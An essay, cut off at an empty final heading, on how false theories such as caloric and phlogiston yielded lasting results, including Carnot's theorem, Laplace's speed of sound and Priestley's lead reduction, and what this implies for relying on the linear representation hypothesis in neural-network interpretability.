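# How false scientific frameworks produced lasting results, and what this means for interpretability of neural networks

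## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Scientists have often drawn correct results from theories that later turned out to be false. In the decades around 1800, many physicists and chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that flows from hot bodies into cold ones. There is no such fluid, but Sadi Carnot's analysis of heat engines and Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound, both carried out in terms of caloric, still have a place in physics. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what such cases show about science. The argument now has a practical side, because AI researchers have cited caloric to defend how they study neural networks.

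Their field is mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as the attempt to understand the computational mechanisms behind what neural networks can do. Safety researchers turn to it because a model's words may be misleading, and they might be able to tell from its internal numbers, for instance, that it is trying to deceive the person it is talking to.

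Much of this work assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent *features* (properties or concepts, such as "this text is about cats") as directions in the space of their internal numbers. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on episode *#452* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 11 November 2024, that everything he had seen so far was consistent with the hypothesis. He added that some results from very small models were still unsettled (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He then raised a worry about researchers investing in the hypothesis as though it were true when nobody knows that it is, asking "isn't that dangerous?"

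Olah answered that science is full of wrong hypotheses, and that people learned a lot by assuming them and pushing them as far as they would go. His example was caloric theory, a comparison suggested by his colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist. Olah said the theory seems silly now, but it is hard to construct an experiment that disproves it, and the people who developed the original combustion engines believed in it. He concluded that there is a virtue in taking hypotheses seriously "even when they might be wrong".

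This claim is fairly modest, since Olah was defending a research strategy and added that researchers should also be able to step back and judge how confident they ought to be. He thought society gains when many people each commit to a different hypothesis, because even a failure then shows that somebody tried hard and it didn't work. But the engine example is weaker than it looks, because the engine builders' belief in caloric does not show that it helped them build engines. They might have managed just as well by trial and error, with any theory of heat or none. The comparison supports his strategy only if the false theory contributed something to the result.

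Safety decisions also require more certainty about individual results than research does. A physicist who spends ten years on a false theory and gets one good equation from it has done well. But a laboratory that releases a model because its internal numbers show no sign of deception needs that particular conclusion to be correct, and needs to know that it is correct when it makes the decision. So it matters which results of a false theory survive, why they survive, and whether anyone could have identified them beforehand.

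### True, useful and lasting

A *framework*, such as caloric theory, is a connected set of assumptions about what exists and how it behaves, within which people do research. A framework's *posits* are the things or processes it assumes but nobody directly observes, such as caloric theory's heat fluid. A *working hypothesis* is an assumption that researchers adopt to guide their work without committing to its truth. Olah proposed treating linear representation in roughly this way. A *durable result* is a law, number, method or prediction that scientists still accept after giving up the framework that produced it.

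People easily confuse three claims about a framework: that it is true, that it is useful, and that its results will last. The history of science has examples of each holding without the others. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, pointed out that eighteenth-century chemists had an atomic theory that worked so badly that most of them dropped it. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was strikingly unsuccessful for about thirty years before geologists adopted it with major changes. Both theories described something real but were of little use for a long time.

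A useful rule can also stop working. The Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the spacing of the planets, gave roughly the right distance for Uranus and then for the dwarf planet Ceres. Anyone judging the rule by its record in 1801 would have thought well of it. But Neptune, discovered later, orbits much closer to the Sun than the rule predicted for the next planet, and astronomers no longer treat the rule as a law.

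### Does success show that a theory is true?

*Scientific realism* is, roughly, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, including what they imply about things nobody can observe. Its best-known defence comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Spelled out, the *no-miracles argument* goes like this:

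1. Scientific theories are successful: they yield correct predictions and let people intervene in nature.
2. If the theories are at least roughly true, and their main posits exist, this success is what one would expect.
3. If they are not, the success is a miracle.
4. So the theories are probably at least roughly true, and their main posits probably exist.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and it depends on what counts as success and as rough truth. Laudan set a lenient standard for success, counting a theory as successful if it had explained a range of things and led to confirmed predictions. A much stricter standard would have left realists with little success to explain. But he thought nobody had defined rough truth well enough to support the second premise. For example, if a theory is roughly true when it has many more true consequences than false ones, it could be roughly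 true and still fail every test so far, because scientists might have tested only the false consequences.

Laudan's main objection was historical. A realist, he argued, would not call a theory of genes approximately true if there were nothing like genes. By that standard a theory whose central posit does not exist is not even roughly true, however well it predicts. He then listed a dozen theories that had once been successful and had central posits that scientists no longer believe in. Caloric, phlogiston and the light-carrying ether are on the list, along with the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy and the four humours of medicine. The argument that philosophers have taken from his paper is the *pessimistic induction*:

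1. Many past theories were successful.
2. By present standards most of those theories were false, and their central posits do not exist.
3. So a theory's success is weak evidence that it is true.
4. Present theories have success in their favour, as the past ones did, so their success is weak evidence that they are true.

If one reads the argument as a forecast that present theories will probably turn out false, Laudan's list must be backed by a fair count of past theories. Laudan offered only a guess that for every successful theory whose posits scientists still accept, there were half a dozen once-successful theories whose posits they now reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks where that ratio comes from and how one should count theories at all. Moti Mizrahi instead randomly sampled 40 theories from a collection of 124 and found that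 scientists had abandoned only 15% of them and still accepted 72%. This is some evidence against the view that most scientific theories end up abandoned, although a pessimist would not take present acceptance as a sign of truth.

The philosopher Peter Lewis raised another difficulty, about base rates. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and that all the true theories succeed, along with 5% of the false ones. That gives 20 true successes and 49 false ones, so a successful theory has only a 29% chance of being true. A historian would find a long list of successful false theories. Yet success would be a rather good test of truth, since it would raise the chance that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. The historian could not conclude from the list alone that success is a bad guide to truth, because the list leaves out all the false theories that failed.

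Stathis Psillos gives a more cautious reading, on which the argument only removes a reason for belief and makes no forecast. If theories as wrong as caloric could succeed, then a present theory's success is not enough by itself to justify believing it. On this reading, counting cases matters less and the details of each case matter more: how impressive the success was, and whether the false part of the theory contributed to it.

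### Two replies

*Selective realism* is the view that we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success. Philip Kitcher and Psillos developed it independently in the early 1990s. Kitcher separated a theory's working posits, which figure in its actual explanations, from its presuppositional posits, which apparently must exist for the explanations to be true but explain nothing themselves. Psillos called the parts that did not contribute to the success idle, and proposed a test that removes one assumption from those scientists used to derive a successful prediction. If the remaining assumptions no longer yield the prediction, and no other available assumption could replace the removed one without loss, then the removed one was indispensable and gets credit for the success. Psillos argued that the successful derivations in caloric theory did not need the assumption that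 heat is a material substance, because a weaker assumption would have been enough. On this account, a durable result outlasts its framework because its derivation never depended on the false part.

*Structural realism*, which John Worrall put forward in 1989, holds that a theory's mathematical structure survives when the theory is replaced, though its account of what things are may not. Worrall was reviving an idea of Henri Poincaré, who told a congress of physicists in Paris in 1900 that equations express real relations between things whose nature stays hidden. Poincaré's main example was a set of laws about reflected light that carried over from the ether theory to the theory of electromagnetism with a quite different interpretation. One way to make "structure" precise is to replace every name for an unobservable thing in a theory with "there is something that…", keeping all the stated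 relations. The result, known as a Ramsey sentence, has exactly the same observable consequences as the original theory but doesn't say what those things are. A structural realist believes only in the relations, whereas a selective realist may keep believing in a particular posit if the theory's success depended on it.

Philosophers still dispute whether either reply answers Laudan. Anyone who has to rely on a theory now faces a further problem. *Small-r realism (2026)*, a draft book chapter on the debate, says that there seems to be no way to identify a theory's indispensable parts when it is first proposed, and that they can remain unclear even in hindsight, as with Carnot's memoir of 1824.

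### Neurons, directions, probes and steering

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each hidden unit, or *neuron*, takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple rule to the total (for example, replacing any negative total with zero), and passes the result on. That result is the neuron's *activation* for the given input. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is good, and nobody decides what any neuron should stand for.

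*The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's plain-language guide to interpretability, uses a network with a single layer of three neurons. Any text fed into the network produces three activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Researchers feed in many texts about cats, average the activations, and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a *direction in activation space*, and they guess that it stands for "cat". The first and third neurons need not mean "cat" individually, since the direction combines the two.

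To test whether a new text is about cats, we multiply each of its activations by the matching entry of the cat direction and add the products. A text with activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.72 + 0 + 0.105, or about 0.83. One with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15. If we classify texts that score above a cut-off, say 0.5, as being about cats, we have a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples with and without the property, because an average over cat texts alone also reflects what all texts have in common.

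*Steering* uses the same direction to change the network's behaviour. Adding (0.8, 0, 0.35) to the second text's activations gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.55), which scores 0.91 on the probe. The rest of the network then computes its output from the altered activations. If the output shifts to cats, the direction affects what the network does, which a probe's score cannot establish. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, and researchers suspect that it represents more features than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

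In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, including Henighan and Olah, did all of this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, and subtracted the average across emotions. When they used the resulting directions as probes, the readings depended on meaning as well as wording. For example, the readings changed when the team raised the dose in a message about taking a painkiller from safe to dangerous and left the other words the same.

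For the steering test, the team had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into ratings like those used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering correlated strongly with the earlier probe results (0.85). This is good evidence that these directions influence the model's stated preferences. It is much weaker evidence that the model represents emotions only as directions, let alone that it represents everything else that way, because the method would produce a direction for each emotion word however the model represented emotions. The team also found that things unrelated to emotion could affect the probe readings, and filtered out part of the signal to reduce this.

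## Caloric: heat as a fluid

The chemist Antoine Lavoisier gave caloric theory its most influential form in the late eighteenth century. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes his caloric as an elastic fluid whose particles repel each other but are attracted to ordinary matter. In this theory, the total amount of caloric never changes, so any that leaves one body must enter another.

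The theory explained a lot with these few assumptions. It held that a heated body expands because the extra caloric particles push each other apart. The fluid's self-repulsion also explained why heat spreads until temperatures are even and why gases are springy. Caloric theorists also recognized that substances differ in heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm them by one degree.

Joseph Black, a leading caloric theorist, found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. He supposed that caloric combines with the particles of water and becomes *latent*, so that it no longer affects a thermometer, and that it becomes *sensible* again when the water freezes. Votsis and Schurz call this explanation ad hoc, because Black didn't say how the combining worked and had no separate evidence for it. But the heat absorbed when ice melts does come back when the water freezes, as Black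 said, and physicists still speak of latent heat.

Caloric theorists used the same distinction between latent and sensible caloric to explain why air gets hot when compressed. According to *Chang's Challenge from Caloric*, a short summary of the philosopher Hasok Chang's work on the theory, they held that temperature was the density of caloric and that latent caloric took up room without affecting temperature. In their account, compressing a gas turned some of its latent caloric into sensible caloric, which raised the temperature.

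### Carnot's theorem

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a given amount of heat could produce, and whether another substance would do better than steam. He compared a heat engine to a waterfall, where falling water can turn a wheel and all of the water still reaches the bottom. Carnot thought that caloric likewise does work by falling from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, and that all of it arrives. On this view, the work depends on how much caloric falls and on the two temperatures.

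His ideal engine is a gas in a cylinder with a piston, and it works between a hot body and a cold one. Psillos (1999), in *Scientific Realism*, goes through its four steps:

1. The gas touches the hot body and slowly expands, taking in heat while its temperature stays the same.
2. The operator removes the hot body. The gas keeps expanding, with no heat coming in, until it has cooled to the temperature of the cold body.
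3. The gas touches the cold body while the operator slowly compresses it, and it gives out heat at the lower temperature.
4. The operator removes the cold body and compresses the gas further, until it has warmed up to the temperature of the hot body.

The hot gas pushes the piston harder than the cold gas resists it, so each cycle yields some work. Heat passes only between things at almost the same temperature, so every step can also run backwards. In reverse, the engine uses the same amount of work to carry the heat from the cold body back to the hot one, as a pump returns water to the top of a waterfall.

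Carnot could now prove that no engine gets more work than a reversible one out of the same caloric falling between the same temperatures. If one did, we could use part of its work to drive the reversible engine backwards and return all the caloric to the hot body. This would restore the starting state with some work left over, and we could repeat it for ever. Carnot took such "unlimited creation of motive power" to be impossible. Since no engine can outperform a reversible one, all reversible engines working between the same temperatures must yield the same work from the same heat, whether they use air, steam or anything else.

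### The error and its repair

Physicists still accept Carnot's theorem, but they reject his assumption that caloric passes through an engine undiminished. Caloric does not exist, and an engine turns some of the heat it takes in into work. James Joule's experiments showed that a fixed amount of heat disappears for each unit of work produced. For example, if a reversible engine running between boiling water at 373 K and melting ice at 273 K (kelvins count degrees from absolute zero) takes in 1000 J of heat, it does 268 J of work and passes on 732 J. Under Carnot's assumption, it would pass on all 1000 J.

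This error leaves a gap in the proof. Suppose that a rival engine gets 300 J of work from 1000 J of heat and passes on 700 J. We use 268 J of its work to run the reversible engine backwards, which takes 732 J from the cold body and delivers 1000 J to the hot one. The hot body has regained all the heat it gave up, and we have 32 J of work left over. That energy came from the cold body, which has lost 32 J of heat, so none was created. The impossibility of perpetual motion, in Carnot's sense, therefore doesn't rule out the rival engine.

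Rudolf Clausius corrected Carnot's theory in 1850. Hutchison (2009) notes in *W. J. M. Rankine and the Rise of Thermodynamics* that he published only narrowly ahead of William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Clausius kept Carnot's idea that an engine must pass heat from a hot body to a cold one, but gave up the claim that all of the heat arrives. He argued that the "total caloric" in a gas was really two quantities, the gas's internal energy, which depends only on its present state, and the heat used up in doing work, which depends on how the gas reached that state.

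Clausius and Thomson kept Carnot's theorem but had to prove it from a new premise, now called the second law of thermodynamics. One version of the law is that no engine can do work merely by drawing heat from a single body. The rival engine would break this law, because combined with the reversible one it would turn 32 J of the cold body's heat into work and change nothing else.

Heat divided by absolute temperature does pass through a reversible engine without loss. The engine above takes in 1000/373 = 2.68 J/K and gives out 732/273 = 2.68 J/K. Clausius introduced this quantity, entropy, in 1865. In Carnot's ideal engine, entropy behaves very much as Carnot thought caloric did, although in real engines friction and uneven temperatures make the total entropy increase.

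### Laplace and the speed of sound

Isaac Newton derived a formula for the speed of sound in air, √(p/ρ), where p is the air's pressure and ρ is its density. At 0 °C the formula gives about 280 m/s, but the true speed is about 331 m/s.

Newton's formula holds only if the air's temperature stays constant while the wave compresses it, so that a 1% increase in density raises the pressure by 1%. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that compression also heats the air. In caloric terms, compression turns latent caloric into sensible caloric, and the wave passes too quickly for this caloric to escape. Because of the heating, the same 1% increase in density raises the pressure by about 1.4%. Sound travels faster in this stiffer air by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, which raises the calculated speed from 280 m/s to 331 m/s.

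The 1.4 is a ratio between two ways of heating air. Warming air by one degree takes more heat if the air is free to expand than if a closed vessel holds it at a fixed volume. A caloric theorist would say that some of the fluid becomes latent in the extra space. To see why this ratio also governs sound, write a small addition of heat to a fixed mass of air as

dq = A dp + B dρ,

where A is the heat needed per unit rise in pressure at fixed density, and B is the heat needed per unit rise in density at fixed pressure. B is negative, because air at fixed pressure becomes denser by cooling. At fixed volume the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature T, so the heat needed per degree is c_v = Ap/T. At fixed pressure the density falls as the temperature rises, so the heat needed per degree is c_p = −Bρ/T. In a sound wave no heat has time to enter or leave, and dq = 0. Therefore

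dp/dρ = −B/A = (c_p/c_v)(p/ρ).

The speed of sound is the square root of dp/dρ. Newton's answer lacked the factor c_p/c_v.

Laplace had to take this ratio from experiments rather than derive it from the nature of caloric. In 1816 he used François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard's measurements of the heat capacities of gases to get 1.5, which would make the speed of sound at 0 °C about 343 m/s. He later had a better value of about 1.37 from Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter, which gives about 328 m/s, within 1% of the true speed. They used Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes's method of suddenly changing the pressure in a large vessel of air and then watching it drift as the temperature evens out. The discrepancy between Newton's formula and the measured speed was already known, but the agreement was still a real test because nobody had adjusted the ratio to fit the speed of sound.

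Caloric theorists also falsely assumed that air at a given pressure and density contains a definite quantity of heat, and that A and B describe how this quantity varies. In fact, air can reach the same pressure and density after absorbing quite different amounts of heat. Psillos points out, in discussing Siméon Denis Poisson's related law for compressed gases, that the assumption does little harm when the changes are very small. For a single small change, A and B are simply two measurable numbers.

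Laplace also derived the laws of gas pressure from the repulsion between caloric particles. William Whewell, in the 1858 edition of his history of the inductive sciences, saw no unexpected confirmation of the theory and complained that Laplace's "assumptions bear a large proportion to the laws explained". Physicists later dropped the repelling particles but kept the formula for the speed of sound, which used a measured ratio where it might have used a detailed theory of the fluid.

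### Freezing water under pressure

William Thomson and his brother James drew a more surprising result from Carnot's theory in the late 1840s. William noticed that, on Carnot's principles, moving heat between two bodies at the same temperature should require no work, so it should be possible to freeze water at 0 °C without doing any work. James saw a problem with this. Water expands when it freezes, so the ice could push a piston and do work that would have come from nowhere.

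James Thomson resolved this problem in *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849) by arguing that water under pressure must freeze at a slightly lower temperature. Freezing it then requires moving heat from the colder water to warmer surroundings, which uses up the work that the expanding ice provides.

James calculated the size of the effect by imagining an engine that runs on ice. Its piston melts ice at 0 °C by compressing it. The operator then raises the pressure, lets the water freeze at a slightly lower temperature, −t, and lowers the pressure. A cubic foot of water expands by 0.087 cubic feet as it freezes. If the extra pressure is p pounds per square foot, the engine does 0.087p foot-pounds of work per cycle. The heat that falls from 0 °C to −t is 4,925 units, where one unit warms a pound of water by 1 °C.

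He still needed to know how much work this heat ought to yield, and here Carnot's theorem was decisive. If all reversible engines get the same work from the same heat, a figure for steam will do for ice. James had such a figure from tables based on Victor Regnault's measurements of steam: one unit of heat yields 4.97 foot-pounds when it falls by one degree near the freezing point. So

4,925 × 4.97 × t = 0.087 × p.

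One atmosphere is 2,120 pounds per square foot, which gives t = 0.0075 °C. James did not try to measure anything so small.

William tested the prediction with a thermometer that contained ether instead of mercury. Its scale covered only about 3 °F, and each division stood for roughly a seventieth of a degree. He sealed it in a glass tube to protect it from the pressure and put it in a strong cylinder full of ice and water. William Thomson's *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated* (1850) reports that a pressure of 8.1 atmospheres lowered the freezing point by 0.106 °F, where the theory gave 0.109. At 16.8 atmospheres the measured drop was 0.232 °F, and the theory gave 0.227. William had expected a poor match, and he put the agreement down partly to chance because his pressure measurements were so crude. By 1880 physicists trusted the effect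 enough to check instruments against it. James Dewar, in *On the Lowering of the Freezing-Point of Water by Pressure* (1880), used it as a severe test of his pressure gauge.

This looks like the kind of success the no-miracles argument is about. The effect was new, the prediction was numerical, and experiment confirmed it within a year or so. Yet the derivation contains the false assumption that heat is conserved. In describing his engine's cycle, James let the freezing continue until all the heat taken from the warmer lake had gone into the colder one. He added in a footnote that this raised questions nobody could yet answer, and that he was relying on the "almost universally adopted supposition of the perfect conservation of heat".

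Keith Hutchison titled his chapter on the episode "No miracle after all" (in *Contemporary Scientific Realism*, 2021), and simple arithmetic supports him. The fraction of its heat that a reversible engine turns into work equals the temperature difference divided by the absolute temperature of the hot body. For the ice engine this is 0.0075/273, or about 0.003%. James's assumption was wrong only about what happened to this tiny fraction, and no thermometer of the time could have detected the difference. The error in the steam figure was also small, because that figure concerned a fall of a single degree.

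Over a wider range of temperatures the mistake would have mattered. If 1000 J of indestructible caloric fell from 373 K to 273 K, and we added up the work one degree at a time using the correct yield for each degree, the total would be 1000 × ln(373/273), or about 312 J. The right answer is 268 J, because some of the heat turns into work along the way, leaving less to fall. The false assumption therefore causes a 16% error for a steam engine but almost none for the ice engine.

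James could have checked this in 1849 if he had been willing to use Joule's results. One atmosphere of extra pressure gives 184 foot-pounds of work per cycle. By Joule's conversion rate, the heat involved is equivalent to nearly seven million foot-pounds.

### Heat from friction

Friction was the most obvious problem for caloric theory. The theory held that the fluid could not be created, so the heat produced by rubbing two surfaces together must have been in them already. Caloric theorists suggested that rubbing lowers a material's capacity for heat, releasing some of its caloric.

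Count Rumford tested this idea in the 1790s with a machine for boring cannon. Using a blunt borer, he brought about 12 kg of cold water to the boil in two and a half hours, while the borer scraped off only about 270 g of metal. The metal powder needed as much heat to warm it by one degree as the same weight of solid metal did. The caloric explanation required its heat capacity to have fallen, so the explanation failed. Humphry Davy reported that he had melted ice by rubbing pieces together. This was another problem for the caloric explanation, because water has a higher heat capacity than ice.

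Most scientists still kept the theory. Votsis and Schurz point out that the rival view, that heat is a motion of particles, was still too undeveloped to compete. Carnot's memoir appeared about 25 years after Rumford's experiments, and James Thomson's paper about 50 years after them. Evidence that heat was not conserved was therefore in print well before either man relied on its conservation.

### Did the fluid do any work?

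Caloric was on Laudan's list, and it has become one of the main test cases for selective realism.

Psillos supports his claim that the theory's successes did not need a material fluid by looking closely at Carnot's wording. Carnot wrote only that, in the last step of his cycle, the compression continues until the gas reaches the temperature of the hot body. Émile Clapeyron added the requirement that the heat given out equal the heat taken in when he restated the argument in 1834. Carnot also wrote in the memoir that the foundation of the theory did not seem "of unquestionable solidity", and in later private notes he suggested abandoning caloric. Psillos concludes that "caloric" was never a central term in the sense that matters to realists, and that they need not worry that it refers to nothing.

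Chang (2002) disagrees in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*. He argues that beliefs about the properties of the material fluid were central to the theory's successes, and that caloric therefore still supports Laudan. He adds that even when part of a theory survives, that is not a good enough reason to think that part is true.

Psillos seems to have the stronger argument about the speed of sound. Caloric theorists explained the heating of compressed air by the release of latent fluid, and this may well have helped Laplace see what Newton had missed. But anyone can observe that compressed air gets hot, and the ratio of 1.4 comes from measurement. Laplace's formula follows from those two facts, whatever heat is.

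Carnot's theorem is a much harder case for Psillos. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Small-r realism* that Carnot could not have done without the false assumption. Carnot pictured an engine as something that passes heat from a hot body to a cold one, and his analysis can't start without this picture. He pictured it this way because he thought heat was indestructible and so had to go somewhere. Someone who believed that heat can turn into work would more naturally expect an ideal engine to convert all of it. Norton also denies that the impossibility of perpetual motion was enough for the later proofs, and the 32 J left over in the example above show that he is right. Those proofs needed the second law in place of Carnot's assumption that heat is conserved.

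Carnot's private notes fit Norton's reading better than Psillos's. In them Carnot remarks that it would be hard to say why an engine needs a cold body, and why it cannot produce motion by consuming the heat of a hot one. Psillos takes this as a difficulty for caloric theory, but the theory could easily explain the need for a cold body, since the fluid does work by falling and needs somewhere to fall to. The question is hard only for someone who has started to think of heat as a kind of motion.

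Part of Psillos's view is still defensible. Carnot's argument depended on heat being conserved, but not on heat being a fluid whose particles repel each other or on its having latent and sensible forms. The idea of a fluid was mainly a reason to believe that heat was conserved. This gives the selective realist only limited support, because the conservation of heat was also false.

There is also some disagreement about what survived. The structural realists Votsis and Schurz find the same structure in the old and new explanations of why heated bodies expand, since in both, more heat means a stronger outward push and so a larger volume. Clausius's version of the theory suggests that "caloric" partly referred to internal energy, which returns to its starting value after each cycle. Entropy is an equally good candidate, because it passes undiminished through Carnot's ideal engine. Myrvold (2019),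 in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that dropping a word can hide a continuity between theories, and asks what people would now be saying if physicists had kept "caloric". Physicists would have had to choose which of two quantities the word named, because caloric had played the roles of both.

In *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, Cañas (2025) argues that historical evidence can settle the dispute over caloric, and compares how well each side has reconstructed what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material. Such evidence can show how firmly Black and Lavoisier believed in the fluid, but it can't settle whether Carnot's proof needed heat to be conserved, because that is a question of logic.

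Whether Carnot needed to assume the conservation of heat depends on the date, because under Psillos's test an assumption is indispensable only if no suitable replacement is available. Timothy Lyons objected that one can nearly always find a replacement, so no assumption would ever count as indispensable. Psillos had tried to block this objection by requiring the replacement to be independently motivated and not ad hoc. The second law meets that requirement, and Clausius had it by 1850, but nobody had stated it in 1824, so by the same test Carnot could not have done without the conservation of heat.

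## Phlogiston: combustion as the release of a substance

Lavoisier's chemistry, which included caloric, replaced an older theory that also explained fire by an unseen substance. Early in the eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl argued that everything that burns contains the same inflammable principle, which he called *phlogiston*, from the Greek for "combustible". In his theory, a burning log produces heat and light by releasing its phlogiston. A metal also loses phlogiston when it rusts, or when heating it in air turns it into a dull powder, which chemists called a *calx*. They concluded that the calx was the simpler substance and the metal a compound. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist who defended the theory until he died, described each metal as phlogiston united to its own calx.

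Phlogiston chemists held that animals also release phlogiston when they breathe. This helped to explain why a candle goes out and a mouse suffocates in a closed jar. Priestley thought the candle goes out because the air takes up phlogiston until it can hold no more (Kusch 2015, *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*). When he found a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned far better than in ordinary air, he called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it had room for much more phlogiston.

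Smelters had known for thousands of years that heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so chemists thought it was rich in phlogiston and passed some to the calx. Stahl found the same exchange in substances other than metals. Vitriolic acid (sulphuric acid) doesn't burn, but it reacts with charcoal to produce sulphur, which does burn, and the charcoal loses its ability to burn.

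Phlogiston doesn't exist, but chemists have kept this way of grouping the changes. Burning, rusting and breathing are all oxidation, in which a substance combines with oxygen, and smelting a metal from its ore is the reverse, reduction. A metal gains oxygen when it burns or rusts, whereas Stahl thought it lost phlogiston. Charcoal restores the metal by taking the oxygen away.

### Lead from inflammable air

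By the early 1780s the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan was arguing that phlogiston was "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen, which iron gives off in acid. If he was right, a calx heated in this gas should absorb it and become metal without charcoal.

Priestley tried this with lead, and described the result to the Royal Society in 1783 in *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air*. He put lead calx on a piece of broken crucible, inside a glass receiver that was full of inflammable air and stood over water. He then heated the calx with sunlight through a 12-inch lens. It went black and ran together as lead, while the water rose in the receiver to replace the vanishing gas. In his most careful trial, 101 ounce measures of gas shrank to 2. (An ounce measure is the volume of an ounce of water.)

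Priestley also heated the calx in every other gas he had. Carbon dioxide, ordinary air, oxygen and several others gave no metal, and sulphur dioxide gave very little. Ammonia worked as well as inflammable air, which made sense to him because he had already turned ammonia into inflammable air with electric sparks.

In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang recounts that the philosopher Alan Musgrave treats the experiment as a successful prediction and the high point of the phlogiston programme. Priestley was more hesitant in his own report. He wrote that he had "no fixed opinion" beforehand, and thought it more likely that the gas would break down and leave some other kind of air behind. He had also seen inflammable air shrink when he heated it in tubes of lead glass. So the prediction followed from Kirwan's version of the theory, but Priestley was not confident that all of it would prove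 correct. The success is still impressive, because the gas might easily have left the calx unchanged.

Priestley then measured how much gas various metals absorbed, which he took to be the amount of phlogiston in them. We can check his figures using modern atomic weights. Freeing 207.2 g of lead from its oxide takes 2.0 g of hydrogen, which fills about 24 litres at 20 °C. That comes to 116 cubic centimetres per gram of lead, or 116 ounce measures per ounce. The table gives the same calculation for the other metals, assuming each calx was the metal's ordinary oxide.

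| Metal | Ounce measures of gas per ounce of metal, as Priestley measured them | Modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 100 to 108 | 116 |
| Bismuth | 185 | 173 |
| Tin | 377 | 405 |
| Copper | 403, 640 or 909, depending on the calx | 379 |
| Iron | 890 | 646 |

His figures for lead, bismuth and tin, and his lowest figure for copper, are within 15% of the modern ones. He knew that his highest copper figure was unreliable because he could smell sulphur dioxide, which had used up some of the gas. A chemist could therefore measure "the phlogiston in an ounce of tin" fairly well, even though none of the gas stayed in the tin.

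In modern terms, the reaction with lead is

223.2 g lead oxide + 2.0 g hydrogen → 207.2 g lead + 18.0 g water.

Priestley was right that hydrogen disappears as lead appears, in a fixed proportion, and that the gas does the same job as charcoal, but he missed the water that forms as well. If lead were calx plus phlogiston, 223.2 g of calx would produce 225.2 g of metal. It produces 207.2 g, because the calx gives up 16.0 g of oxygen. Priestley was sure the metal had gained weight and often tried to show it, but he could not get a reliable figure because some of the calx always vaporised and scattered. He also could not notice a little new water, because the receiver already stood over water. When he later repeated the experiment over mercury, the new water was visible.

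### The weight problem

Chemists had long known that metals get heavier when they turn into calx, and Robert Boyle had confirmed it in the seventeenth century. Lead gains 16.0 g for every 207.2 g of metal, or nearly 8%. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the metal only loses something, especially if phlogiston has weight, as Stahl thought it did.

Some chemists replied that phlogiston has negative weight, so that a body becomes lighter by taking it in. Priestley recalled that this opinion had had "great patrons", although Chang thinks only a small number of people held it. The arithmetic works if the phlogiston in 207.2 g of lead weighs −16.0 g, because that is the weight of the missing oxygen with a minus sign. But a chemist could find this number only by weighing the metal and its calx, and the idea was meant to explain the difference between those weights. Nobody derived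 a new prediction from the idea. It also fits badly with the lead experiment, because inflammable air has weight, and a phlogiston chemist could hardly claim Priestley's result as a success while saying that phlogiston has negative weight.

The French chemist Antoine Baumé suggested instead that fire enters the metal as the phlogiston leaves, and that the fire is heavier than the phlogiston. This version had testable consequences, which Lavoisier checked in a 1783 paper (translated in Best 2015, *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I*). Iron gains more than a third of its weight when it turns to calx, so the fire would have to be very heavy, yet Lavoisier could detect no weight in the heat that 4.9 g of burning phosphorus gave off. And if fire passed through glass into the metal, a sealed vessel would gain weight as the metal inside turned to calx, but Lavoisier reported that it does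 not get heavier.

A more sensible reply was that the metal releases phlogiston but also takes in something from the air. Kirwan thought this was often "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), which he believed was a compound of phlogiston and dephlogisticated air. But Henry Cavendish had exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and got water instead. Kirwan answered that the two gases make water at high temperatures and fixed air at low ones. Other chemists then found that a calx yields fixed air only if it contains carbon as an impurity, and in 1791 Kirwan gave up the theory.

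Cavendish's version was harder to refute. He took water to be an element, inflammable air to be water with phlogiston added, and dephlogisticated air to be water with phlogiston removed. A metal turning to calx would then lose phlogiston and gain water. This explains both the extra weight and the water in Priestley's experiment, and Priestley adopted this explanation. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" whether he or Lavoisier was nearer the truth. Blumenthal and Ladyman's *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791*, however, argues that each of the main late phlogiston theories either reached an impasse or had features that other phlogiston chemists would not accept.

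### What Lavoisier got wrong

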